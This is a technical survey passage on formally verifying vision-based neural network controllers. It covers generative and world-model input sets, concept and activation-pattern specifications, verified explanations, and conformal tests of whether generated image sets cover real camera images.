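With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 96th smallest distance. If a new starting state comes from the same distribution, its two trajectories stay within this distance of each other with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 runs, the method gives no bound. Geng and colleagues enlarge the final set of states by this distance before comparing it with the goal.

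| Task | 95% distance with the GAN | 95% distance with the decoder | Successful cells proved | Proved after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The pole must end within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright. Enlarging the set by 0.093 takes up almost half of that margin, which explains the fall from 85% to 13%. Small errors also grow quickly in pole balancing.

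The "real" system in these experiments is the simulator's own renderer. The bound holds for 95% of starts across the whole starting region, so it could fail for every start in up to 180 of the pole's 3,600 cells. It also applies only to conditions covered by the comparison runs, which excludes dusk if nobody recorded a run then.

### Sunlight as a latent variable

Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state has no variation for a verifier to check. Their stochastic world model has latent variables again, but each one is a physical quantity with a stated range. In their colour version of the braking system, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can therefore tell that the proof covers daylight at any solar altitude in one simulated town, but not rain, fog or darkness.

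The model first turns the state into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that later layers combine into the image. The sun's altitude enters through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which rescales and shifts each map as a whole:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h; z) = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z).$$

Here $h$ is a feature map, and $\gamma(z)$ and $\beta(z)$ are single numbers for that map, each a linear function of $z$ plus a constant. The model applies FiLM to the last set of feature maps and again to the image just before the final tanh. Since FiLM applies the same $\gamma(z)$ and $\beta(z)$ at every position in a map, the state still determines where things are, and the sun mostly changes how they look.

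The simplicity of FiLM also limits how the sun's altitude can affect the image. For a fixed state, the two FiLM steps make each pixel a quadratic function of the altitude, followed by the tanh. As the sun climbs, a pixel can therefore switch between brightening and darkening at most once, so the model cannot represent a patch of road that goes from sun to shade to sun and back to shade.

The only unusual operation for a verifier is the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$, since both vary within a query. Akinwande and colleagues bound this product between planes, using a standard method called McCormick relaxation. Suppose the factor $1 + \gamma(z)$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a feature lies between 0 and 1. At the midpoint of both ranges, the true product is 0.5, and the planes allow any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Halving the range of sun altitudes halves the width of that interval.

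Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames from 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained the model on 150 of the drives and kept the other 90 for validation and testing. Training took about 30 seconds, and the model has fewer than 29,000 parameters.

### How the fidelity comparison chose its latents

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the GANs from earlier work by generating each held-out frame from its recorded state. In the table, lower pixel error and higher structural similarity are better.

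| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled ReLU network | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
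| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The largest improvement in pixel error is for colour, but that comparison is also the least fair. According to the paper's appendix, the colour world model received the true sun altitude of every frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed in the middle of their range, so only the world model could adjust its lighting to the frame. It would be fairer to search for the latent values that bring each generator's output closest to the frame.

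The other comparisons don't have this problem, because the world models also ran with their latent variables in the middle. In grey, the world model's pixel error is only 10% lower than the GAN's, though its structural similarity is much higher. The training images for the braking GANs are unpublished, so they may have shown different scenes from the test frames, which would put the GANs at a disadvantage. In the taxiing comparison, the distilled network had an advantage because its training data included the test frames, but it still did worse than a world model about a fifth of its size. This result is probably the best evidence in the table for the new design.

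### Five analyses for each cell

To verify the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues apply five analyses to the same grid of 10,000 cells, mostly from cheap to expensive:

- Falsification simulates at least 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values per cell. One confirmed collision marks the whole cell as unsafe.
- Forward analysis bounds the reachable states step by step. It also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make them tighter.
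- Adaptive refinement splits a cell into smaller ones, usually up to 36, and can also split on individual ReLUs.
- Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
- Backward analysis starts from the collision and works out which states could lead to it. The tool carries the forward bounds to some intermediate step and then shows that no state within them can reach a collision in the time that remains.

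| | Grey images, GAN of Cai and colleagues | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by adjusted slopes and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Open | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

With grey images, the procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and left none undecided. Of the 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 went to cells that Cai and colleagues' method had left undecided, and less than 10 went to the 2,669 cells it could prove safe. Backward analysis made the biggest difference, probably because forward bounds get looser with every step and a drive can last up to 238 steps. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, since it had worked for Cai and colleagues.

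They describe over 80% of the colour cells as resolved, but that includes unsafe cells, and only 47% of all colour cells are proved safe. All but three of the unresolved cells still need to be analysed. Finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours if compute time rises as it did for grey images.

The number of unsafe cells is a poor measure of the vision network, because in most of the 3,464 unsafe cells the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance and no controller could prevent the collision. These cells make up nearly a third of the grid. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop.

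The proofs also depend on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Akinwande and colleagues check the final signs in higher precision, but they don't claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

### What changed between the grey and colour results

For grey images, Akinwande and colleagues kept the released GAN and its tiny latent range. Because the problem was unchanged, the rise from 2,669 to 6,536 proved cells is a real improvement in verification, though it took nearly three times the reported GPU-hours. The problem is still narrow, with hardly any variation in the images.

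The released colour GAN has 3.86 million parameters, and its verification query didn't fit into the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a world model less than a hundredth of the size. The smaller model is easier to bound, and its images look more like the test frames. But it gives the controller a different input set, so the colour result doesn't show whether the controller is safe on the original GAN's images.

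For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced part of the system being verified, the perception head, which is the network that reads the distance from the image. The released head uses attention, which compares every part of an image with every other part and is hard to bound. They used a convolutional head instead. To measure how much computation this saves, they spent about 10 GPU-hours on each of three heads, starting from the same block of cells.

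| Perception head | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The head that is hardest to verify estimates distances more than twice as accurately as the others, so a car maker might reasonably prefer it. The colour benchmark is still unsolved for that head.

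### A sun that can jump between frames

During training, the sun stayed at one altitude for a whole drive, but in the proof $z_t$ may take any value in its range at every step, independently of the previous step. The verifier must therefore allow for noon in one frame and sunset a twentieth of a second later.

A cell proved safe under this assumption is also safe when the sun stands still, because a constant altitude is one of the sequences the proof covers. The cost is that some safe systems will fail. Suppose a vehicle overcorrects, so that its next distance from the centreline is

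$$x_{t+1} = -0.5\,x_t + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is an error of up to 1 metre caused by the light. Starting from the centreline with a constant error of 1 metre, the vehicle goes to 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, and is never more than 1 metre away. If the error switches sign at every step, the positions are 1, −1.5, 1.75, and the distance approaches 2 metres. With a margin of 1.5 metres, the vehicle is safe in any steady light, but the verifier will correctly report that it isn't safe in a light that can jump.

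The same applies to the taxiing aircraft. The generator's latent variables partly represent the aircraft's position along the runway. In reality this position increases steadily, but the proof allows the centreline dashes to appear and vanish in any order.

A counterexample from such a model may therefore depend on a sequence of images that couldn't occur, even if each image is realistic. In the braking benchmark, such sequences can explain few of the unsafe cells, because in most of them the car is too close to stop whatever the camera shows. They could matter more in the open cells, or with a latent variable that affects the controller more strongly.

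Treating the sun's altitude as a third state variable that never changes would remove these impossible sequences. Dividing the altitude into ten bands would increase the grid from 10,000 cells to 100,000. Each cell would be easier to verify, because the sun could move only within its band, but nobody has measured whether that would make up for the larger number of cells.

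## Features, concepts and explanations as a link to realistic data

Engineers understand the sun's altitude in Akinwande and colleagues' world model, but the verifier still has to propagate its bounds through an image generator. Several groups have tried to avoid the generator by describing the input set in terms of what a network detects in an image, such as a bend in the road or a stop sign. The verifier then reasons about the detection.

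### Bounds on internal features

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. One requirement was that the output never correspond to steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, but people can label photographs with it. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network, the input property characterizer, on such labels. It takes as input the features, which are the values computed by one of the Audi network's last layers, rather than the photograph itself.

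Write $F$ for the layers up to that point, $H$ for the rest, and $c$ for the characterizer. The query becomes

$$\forall v \in V:\; c(v) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; H(v) \text{ is not "far left"},$$

where $V$ is a set of feature values. If $F(x)$ lies in $V$ for every real photograph $x$, the proof covers every photograph that the characterizer recognises as a right bend. As with Hanspal and Lomuscio's encoding head, the verifier never has to analyse $F$, which contains most of the network.

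Cheng and colleagues compute $V$ by running the whole training set through the network and recording the lowest and highest value of each feature. A feature that stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 is given that range in the proof. One could also compute $V$ by propagating bounds from all possible images, but the counterexamples would then correspond to pictures without texture, which experts reject. A new image may produce a value outside the recorded range, so while the car is driving, a monitor checks the features of every frame and raises a warning if one leaves its range. This tests part of the premise with little computation.

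Separate ranges for each feature were too loose for many proofs. Suppose two features rise together, with training values $(0, 0.1)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.9)$. The ranges also allow $(0, 0.9)$, although no training image had values close to that. In the training data, the difference between the two features stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, and adding this condition excludes $(0, 0.9)$. Cheng and colleagues sometimes recorded such differences for neighbouring features, and the monitor can check them too.

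With images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved the requirement about the far left, provided the monitor raises no warning. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. They don't report how long the proofs took.

For some properties, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did about as well as chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that the network's last layers discard information that doesn't affect the output. An engineer would want to catch a network that wrongly ignores neighbouring traffic, but the method can't state a requirement about that traffic.

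Even a better characterizer will miss some bends. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it. Cheng and colleagues claim a guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images used for the characterizer. This probability can be misleading if bends are rare. Suppose 1% of images show a sharp right bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.005 and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof doesn't cover half of all sharp right bends.

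### A second network in the specification

Like the encoding head, the characterizer depends on the network it helps to test, so it will probably leave out a right bend that the Audi network mistakes for a left one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network that reads the image itself, which they call a specification network. In their leading example, $f$ controls a car and $g$ is a separately trained stop-sign detector:

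$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}.$$

The notation is NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). The first bracket restricts the inputs, here by giving both networks the same image. The middle part runs the networks, and the last bracket contains the requirement.

To check it, Xie and colleagues introduce a variable for every neuron in both networks and write down how each neuron depends on those before it. They then ask a solver for values that satisfy

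$$(\text{equations of } f) \wedge (\text{equations of } g) \wedge (x_1 = x_2) \wedge (y_2 = \text{yes}) \wedge (y_1 \ne \text{decelerate}).$$

If there are no solutions, the property holds. Any solution contains an image that the detector accepts and for which the controller doesn't brake. The solver needs no new theory, since two ReLU networks with a shared input form a larger ReLU network. Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to accept several networks without substantial changes to its core.

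The input set is now every image for which $g$ outputs "yes", which assumes that $g$ will output "yes" for every stop sign the car meets. Xie and colleagues recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish reference detectors. They have released their own networks, but an official detector is still only a proposal.

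The experiments do not test the braking car, because they contain no controller. They use classifiers for handwritten digits and for traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, with at most 35 neurons in a hidden layer. Five sets of networks gave 2,200 queries in all.

| Requirement | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector recognises a class, the classifier outputs it | Refuted, with one timeout | Proved for every network |
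| If the image resembles the training data, a correct answer is also a confident one | Refuted | Refuted |
| Two networks compute nearly the same function | Refuted | Refuted |

The proved queries are the 50 on traffic signs in the first row (ten classes, five repeats). This result is surprisingly good because the property places no condition on the image, so the detector and the classifier would have to agree even on random noise. One wouldn't expect that from two separately trained networks, and the digit networks didn't agree in this way.

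A detector that never recognises anything would produce the same result, because "if the detector recognises a stop sign, the car brakes" would then be vacuously true of every car, whether or not it brakes. Xie and colleagues attribute the proofs to the low resolution of the images and don't report whether the detectors ever recognised anything. To find out, one could run each detector on a few real signs or use the solver to search for an input that the detector accepts. A detector that accepts only one real sign in ten could still pass this test, but a proof that relies on it wouldn't cover the signs it misses.

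The requirement in the second row uses an autoencoder to keep noise out of the input set. An image $x$ counts as realistic if the autoencoder reproduces it closely:

$$d(x, g(x)) \le \varepsilon.$$

Without the condition that an autoencoder must reproduce the image closely, the counterexamples for digits were noise, and none resembled a real digit. Xie and colleagues show two counterexamples found with the condition, and these are much more meaningful. But their autoencoder compresses each image to ten neurons, and it had to reproduce every pixel to within 0.05 to 0.14. Many real digits would probably fail such a strict test and so be left out of the input set.

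### Neuron activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, 2022) also define the input set inside the network under test, but without training a characterizer. They call a ReLU neuron activated if its output is positive. A neuron activation pattern lists some neurons that must be activated and some that must not, and the rest can be either. The input set is every image that matches the pattern.

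To build the pattern for a digit, they run all its training images through the network and choose a threshold $\delta$. Neurons activated by at least a share $\delta$ of the images go on the first list, and neurons activated by at most $1-\delta$ go on the second. Suppose four neurons are activated by 100%, 99.5%, 40% and 0% of the images. With $\delta = 1$, the pattern fixes only the first and last neurons. With $\delta = 0.99$, it also fixes the second neuron, so fewer images follow it.

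Every neuron that the pattern fixes also saves the verifier a case split. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the extreme, where the pattern fixes every neuron. The verifier then has no cases to split, but the input set is tiny.

The table adds up Geng and colleagues' counts for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
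|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At $\delta = 0.99$, Marabou proved that the network labels every input with the pattern for 1 as a 1, without any limit on the pixels. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow this pattern. Proofs around training images would cover none of them, because two images of the same digit differ by far more than the pixel noise that verifiers can handle. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once at $\delta = 0.99$, but at $\delta = 1$ they could construct such inputs for every pair of digits.

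The 84% figure applies only to the digit 1. One network labels an image as a 4 even though the image follows the pattern for 9 and lies within 0.3 per pixel of a real 9. For the digit 1, the proof shows that the network labels every image with the pattern as a 1, but not that every such image is a 1. It also doesn't guarantee that a test image keeps its label under noise, because a small change may switch one neuron and take the image out of the pattern.

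They also took seven digits for which an adversarial example was already known and required the altered images to follow the $\delta = 0.99$ pattern. All seven were then provably robust to changes of 0.05 per pixel, and six to changes of 0.3. The known adversarial examples still fool the network, but they are no longer in the input set because they don't follow the pattern. A system could use the proof by rejecting every image that doesn't follow the pattern of its predicted digit, but it would also reject about a fifth of ordinary test digits.

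On CIFAR-10, three of seven photographs were provably robust to changes of 0.12 when $\delta = 0.9$ and only one wrong label had to be ruled out for each. Geng and colleagues don't report how many CIFAR-10 photographs follow these patterns. At the same threshold, 8% of the digits follow them.

### Concepts read through a vision-language model

An activation pattern has no name that an engineer could put in a requirement. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write requirements about named concepts in a language called Con_spec, for example

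$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

In words: whenever the network answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears.

The strength of a concept comes from CLIP, the model that places images and text in one space. Mangal and colleagues average the vectors of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction $q$ for each concept. The strength is the cosine of the angle between $q$ and the image's vector. Putting CLIP's image encoder into the proof would be far too expensive. They instead fit a linear map from the features $w$ of the network under test to CLIP's space, $z = Mw + d$. "Wheels over ears" then means

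$$\frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\lVert q_{\text{wheels}} \rVert} > \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\lVert q_{\text{ears}} \rVert}.$$

The length of $z$ appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving a linear condition on $w$. The tested network, a ResNet-18, has only one linear layer after these features, so the whole query is a linear program that takes seconds to solve.

The requirements came from a dataset of ten classes in which people had labelled 18 attributes. Comparing attributes that are common in a class with ones that aren't gave 522 requirements, 72 of them for trucks. The attempted proofs covered the requirements that held for more than 95% of the training images. The input set was a box in feature space, with a range for each of the 512 features taken from images of the class, much as in Cheng and colleagues' method.

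Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Dividing the truck images into 11 groups by activation pattern, each with its own box, reduced the violations. But every requirement held on only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, and each of those contained a single input. The researchers found that violations often came from combinations of feature values that lie in the box but don't come from realistic images. They have shown that a solver can answer questions about concepts for a large network, but not that the network uses sensible concepts over a realistic range of images.

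The concept reading can also reproduce the network's mistakes. In one of their examples, the ResNet misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies it correctly when given the photograph, but also classifies it as a ship when given the ResNet's features through the linear map. A requirement about planes would then not cover the misclassified photograph. A specification network that takes the pixels as input avoids this dependence, but the verifier then has to analyse both networks in full.

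### From a sentence to a query

Elboher and colleagues built a tool that keeps the detector out of the proof. A language model takes a requirement, such as the one about the bird's hidden beak, and extracts an object ("bird beak") and an operation from a fixed list that includes removal, noise and brightness. A second model, Grounding DINO, looks for the object in one photograph and draws a box around it. If the user approves the box, the tool writes an ordinary robustness query about the pixels inside, which any existing verifier can handle.

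The language models identified the object correctly in 85 to 98% of cases and the operation in 95 to 100%. Finding the object in a bird photograph was harder, with the best setting right 55% of the time and the worst 23%. At least one setting found the right place for 83% of the queries, but someone has to recognise which setting did.

Elboher and colleagues show one complete run, which produced a counterexample, but they don't report how many queries the verifier proved or refuted. Their results therefore show that a sentence can be turned into a query, but provide little evidence about whether bird classifiers still work when beaks are hidden. They also describe a version for sound, with requirements such as detecting a siren over drilling noise, but they haven't built the part that locates the sounds.

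The approval step is an advantage over a detector inside the proof, because a person can see that a box has missed the beak before the verifier starts, while nobody sees the stop signs that a specification network rejects. However, the guarantee covers only one photograph, so a person has to check the box for every new one. The box also describes occlusion only roughly. A branch in front of the beak would extend beyond the box and cast a shadow on the rest of the bird.

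### Explanations that a verifier can prove

All these methods start from a requirement and look for the images it applies to. A provable explanation starts from one image and finds pixels that can change without affecting the answer. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, divide the pixels of an image $x$ into an explanation $A$ and a remainder $B$ such that

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \;\text{ and }\; |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for } i \in B \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

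The label stays the same if the pixels in $A$ are fixed, even when all the pixels in $B$ change at once by up to $\epsilon$ each. The explanation must also be minimal, meaning that the label could change if any one pixel in $A$ were also allowed to change.

VeriX tests pixels one at a time. It adds each pixel to those already free and uses a verifier to check whether the label could then change. If the label can't change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the pixel joins the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how the label changes.

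Take a camera with four pixels. The first two show a signal lamp and the other two show the wall behind it. A network reports "lit" if the score

$$4x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - x_4 - 3.6$$

is positive. For the image $(0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2)$, the score is 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, changing one pixel can lower the score by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.2, in that order. Testing the wall first gives:

| Pixel tested | Pixels free in this test | Lowest score | Result |
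|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | Stays free |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0.1 | Stays free |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.3 | Joins the explanation |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4 | −0.7 | Joins the explanation |

The explanation is the lamp, and the wall can vary by 0.2. This result depends on the order in which the tool tests the pixels. If it tests pixel 2 first, that pixel is free to vary, and the other three must all be in the explanation. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is larger. VeriX therefore ranks the pixels by how sensitive the network is to each and starts with those it is least sensitive to.

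Real explanations can be less intuitive. For a handwritten 2, VeriX's explanation included parts of the black background as well as the white stroke, because the network can rule out a 0 or a 3 only if certain pixels are not white.

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) improved both steps in a successor called VeriX+. It ranks pixels by computing bounds on the score for changes of up to $\epsilon$, which made explanations for traffic signs 38% smaller. It also tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the test fails, which helped cut the time for MNIST by 90%. If the verifier runs out of time on a test, VeriX+ adds the pixel to the explanation anyway. The proof about the free pixels remains sound, but the added pixel can look important when it isn't.

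### From an explanation to an input set

An explanation can help an engineer decide where crude pixel noise is good enough and where the input set needs a more realistic description. In the lamp example, a verifier can prove the label for independent noise on all four pixels only below 0.0625. The explanation shows that the wall isn't the main problem, so the engineer doesn't need to model its shadows and stains in detail. Without the explanation, the engineer might conclude from the low bound that the network tolerates hardly any change.

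The lamp pixels need more care. The counterexample for pixel 2 is $(0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$, in which half of the lamp goes dim and the other half doesn't. If the lamp is a single bulb, its pixels dim together, and one parameter $t$ describes this:

$$\big(0.8(1-t),\; 0.7(1-t),\; 0.3+a,\; 0.2+b\big).$$

The earlier proof doesn't cover this set, because it fixed the lamp pixels at exactly 0.8 and 0.7. With the lamp 5% dimmer, the score falls by 0.23, and noise of 0.2 on the wall can now change the label. The specifier has to choose limits for both the dimming and the wall noise, then run a new query. For $t$ between 0 and 0.05 and wall noise of up to 0.1, the score is at least $0.5 - 0.23 - 0.2 = 0.07$, which proves the label. This proof assumes that the lamp dims by at most 5%, which has to be checked by measuring the lamp.

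This use of explanations is still a proposal. Wu, Wu and Barrett use them to understand individual decisions, including those of a network for aircraft taxiing, but suggest in a footnote that a suitable $\epsilon$ would keep the counterexamples within the real data. A small $\epsilon$ keeps them close to the original image, but the half-dimmed lamp is also close to it, and a single bulb would never produce it. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the size of an explanation helps to flag wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. A large explanation means that many pixels have to stay fixed for the answer to be safe. This is an observed tendency, and an unfamiliar image can still have a small explanation.

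An explanation also describes what the network relies on, which may not be what it should rely on. Suppose a network outputs "road clear", and VeriX proves that the pixels of one lane can take any value without changing the output. Those values include every picture of a pedestrian standing there, so the proof shows that the network would still output "road clear" with a pedestrian in the lane. The proof doesn't justify specifying the lane without a realistic model.

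## Testing whether the input set covers real images

An engineer can check a limit on how much a lamp dims by measuring the lamp. A road image generator has no single quantity to measure, so researchers compare its output with images from the camera.

A test of whether the generated set covers real images has to look for real images that the set leaves out, because these omissions make a completed proof misleading. Unrealistic images in the set cause false alarms, which waste time but don't undermine a completed proof. Realistic output doesn't guarantee coverage, because a generator that always returned the same perfectly realistic image of a runway would cover almost nothing.

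### The distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues, who verified the taxiing aircraft, measure coverage with a recall metric. For an image $x$ taken in state $s$, they find the closest image that the generator can draw for that state:

$$D(x, s) = \min_{z \in Z} \lVert x - g(s,z) \rVert_2.$$

The test compares each real image with the best match the generator can produce by varying the latent variables while the state stays fixed. Fixing the state prevents a view from the left of the runway from counting as covered just because it resembles a generated view from the right.

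An ordinary search over $z$ might stop at an image that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall, so Katz and colleagues use a verifier adapted to optimisation, which considers the whole range of latent values. They measure recall at a chosen radius $r$ as the share of images with $D \le r$. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, but most of the differences they found were small and spread over the whole image.

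The small network that Katz and colleagues had trained directly as a GAN drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, and the metric detected this failure. The network's distances were larger and more spread out than those of the distilled network. In its worst case, the nearest generated image lacked large sections of a dash. The distilled network's worst case was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line, in a state near the limit of the allowed range. These worst cases are more useful to an engineer than the average because they show what kind of image is missing.

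Katz and colleagues calculated these distances for the 10,000 images used to train the generator, and a generator usually reproduces its training images more closely than new ones. All the images also come from the same 200 metres of runway. Calculating the distances for held-out images from another stretch would be a fairer test of coverage.

### Why pixel error and realism aren't enough

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* does use held-out frames, but it reports average pixel error and average structural similarity, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose a generator has a pixel error of 0.01 on 99% of frames and 0.3 on the other 1%, perhaps those with another aircraft in view. The root mean square error over all frames is

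$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01^2 + 0.01 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.032,$$

which is the score of the best taxiing world model. The score doesn't reveal whether a generator is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong on one frame in a hundred.

Most of those scores also come from a single setting of the latent variables, and another image in the set may be closer. The error on each frame, multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, is therefore an upper limit on the frame's distance $D$. A list of these errors would be useful evidence of coverage, but the average alone is not.

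Structural similarity compares small patches of two images and averages the results. If a generator leaves out a pedestrian who fills 20 of 1,024 pixels, most patches still match and the score hardly falls.

Inspecting generated images by eye doesn't show whether the input set covers real images. An inspector would probably approve the generator that draws only gaps between dashes, because the aircraft's camera often sees such a gap. Selecting images by high density doesn't ensure coverage either. VeriFlow's level sets contain the images to which the flow assigns the highest density, and a real image may not be among them.

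Another test is to compare how the controller reacts to real and generated images. Katz and colleagues found similar noise in the control network's estimates on both, and simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions followed similar paths with both kinds of images. Akinwande and colleagues plot the middle half of the estimates at each position or distance. These comparisons are reassuring about typical images, but the plots leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates, where the effect of a missing image would most likely appear.

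### From a distance to a guarantee

A measured distance is useful when the verifier proves the property on an enlarged set. For a given pair of images, Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image within $\delta$ of the real one. To give a guarantee about future images, this requirement must hold with a known probability.

Suppose a new image $x$ from state $s$ satisfies $D(x,s) \le d$ with probability at least $1-a$. Suppose also that a sound verifier has proved

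$$\forall s \in S,\; z \in Z,\; \lVert e \rVert_2 \le d:\quad Q\big(s,\, f(g(s,z)+e)\big).$$

If $D(x,s) \le d$, then $x = g(s,z) + e$ for some allowed $z$ and some $e$ no longer than $d$. The proof covers this image, so the property holds. The network can fail only when $D(x,s) > d$, and therefore

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\le\; \Pr[D(x,s) > d] \;\le\; a.$$

The derivation uses only the fact that every failure is also a case of $D > d$. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of the same form for errors in a network's estimates instead of distances between images.

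A real image is covered only if a nearby generated image has the same state or label. For the two-pixel camera with $g(s) = (s, 1-s)$, a network that estimates $s$ by reading the first pixel makes no error on any generated image. But suppose a reflection in state 0.7 causes the camera to produce $(0.2, 0.8)$. This is the generated image for $s = 0.2$, so its distance to the generated set is zero, yet the network is wrong by 0.5. The generated image for the true state is $(0.7, 0.3)$, which is 0.71 away. A test that compares images from the same state would therefore count the image as missing, but only if the true state was recorded accurately.

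A larger $d$ covers more real images but makes the property harder to prove. For the braking system's colour images, the gap between generated and camera images is far too large. The world model's pixel error of 0.1181 over 3,072 values corresponds to a distance of about 6.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ball of that radius contains images in which 14 of the 1,024 pixels have changed from black to white. That change could probably hide a distant car, in which case no network could give the right distance to the car on the whole enlarged set. A better choice of latent values might reduce the gap for some frames, but the generator would need to improve a lot before the combined guarantee became useful for this system.

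### Setting the distance with held-out images

Conformal prediction, which gave the 95% distances between trajectories for the deterministic decoder, can also set $d$. With 999 held-out images in known states and $a = 0.01$, the same formula gives the rank $\lceil 1000 \times 0.99 \rceil = 990$, so $d$ is the 990th smallest value of $D$. If a new image comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances. It exceeds $d$ only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most $10/1000 = 0.01$.

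A search that misses the nearest generated image can only overestimate the distance, so $d$ may be larger than needed but never too small.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For any one set of 999 images, the share of new images beyond $d$ will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. A larger set narrows this range.

"From the same source" is a strict condition. It requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Calibration frames from one sunny drive don't meet this condition if the new image comes from a drive in the rain. The engineer also can't calibrate with images used to train or select the generator. If dusk images are rare, the 1% could include all of them.

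The engineer could also first find the largest $d$ for which the proof succeeds, then check held-out images against it. If none of 299 independent images lies beyond $d$, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of new images will lie beyond it, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. This order avoids calibrating a distance for which the proof then fails.

### What happens over a whole drive

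A braking run in the benchmark can last 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. If each image lies beyond $d$ with probability at most 0.001, the probability that at least one image does is at most

$$238 \times 0.001 = 0.238.$$

A guarantee of 99.9% per image has become one of 76.2% per drive, so the chance of at least one miss in a drive is at most 23.8%. The union bound behind this figure makes no assumption about how the misses are related. If they were independent, the chance would be about 21%. If the same few drives contained all of them, it could be as low as 0.1%. Fog usually lasts for a whole drive, so misses probably occur in the same drives, but an engineer can't claim the lower figure without measuring it.

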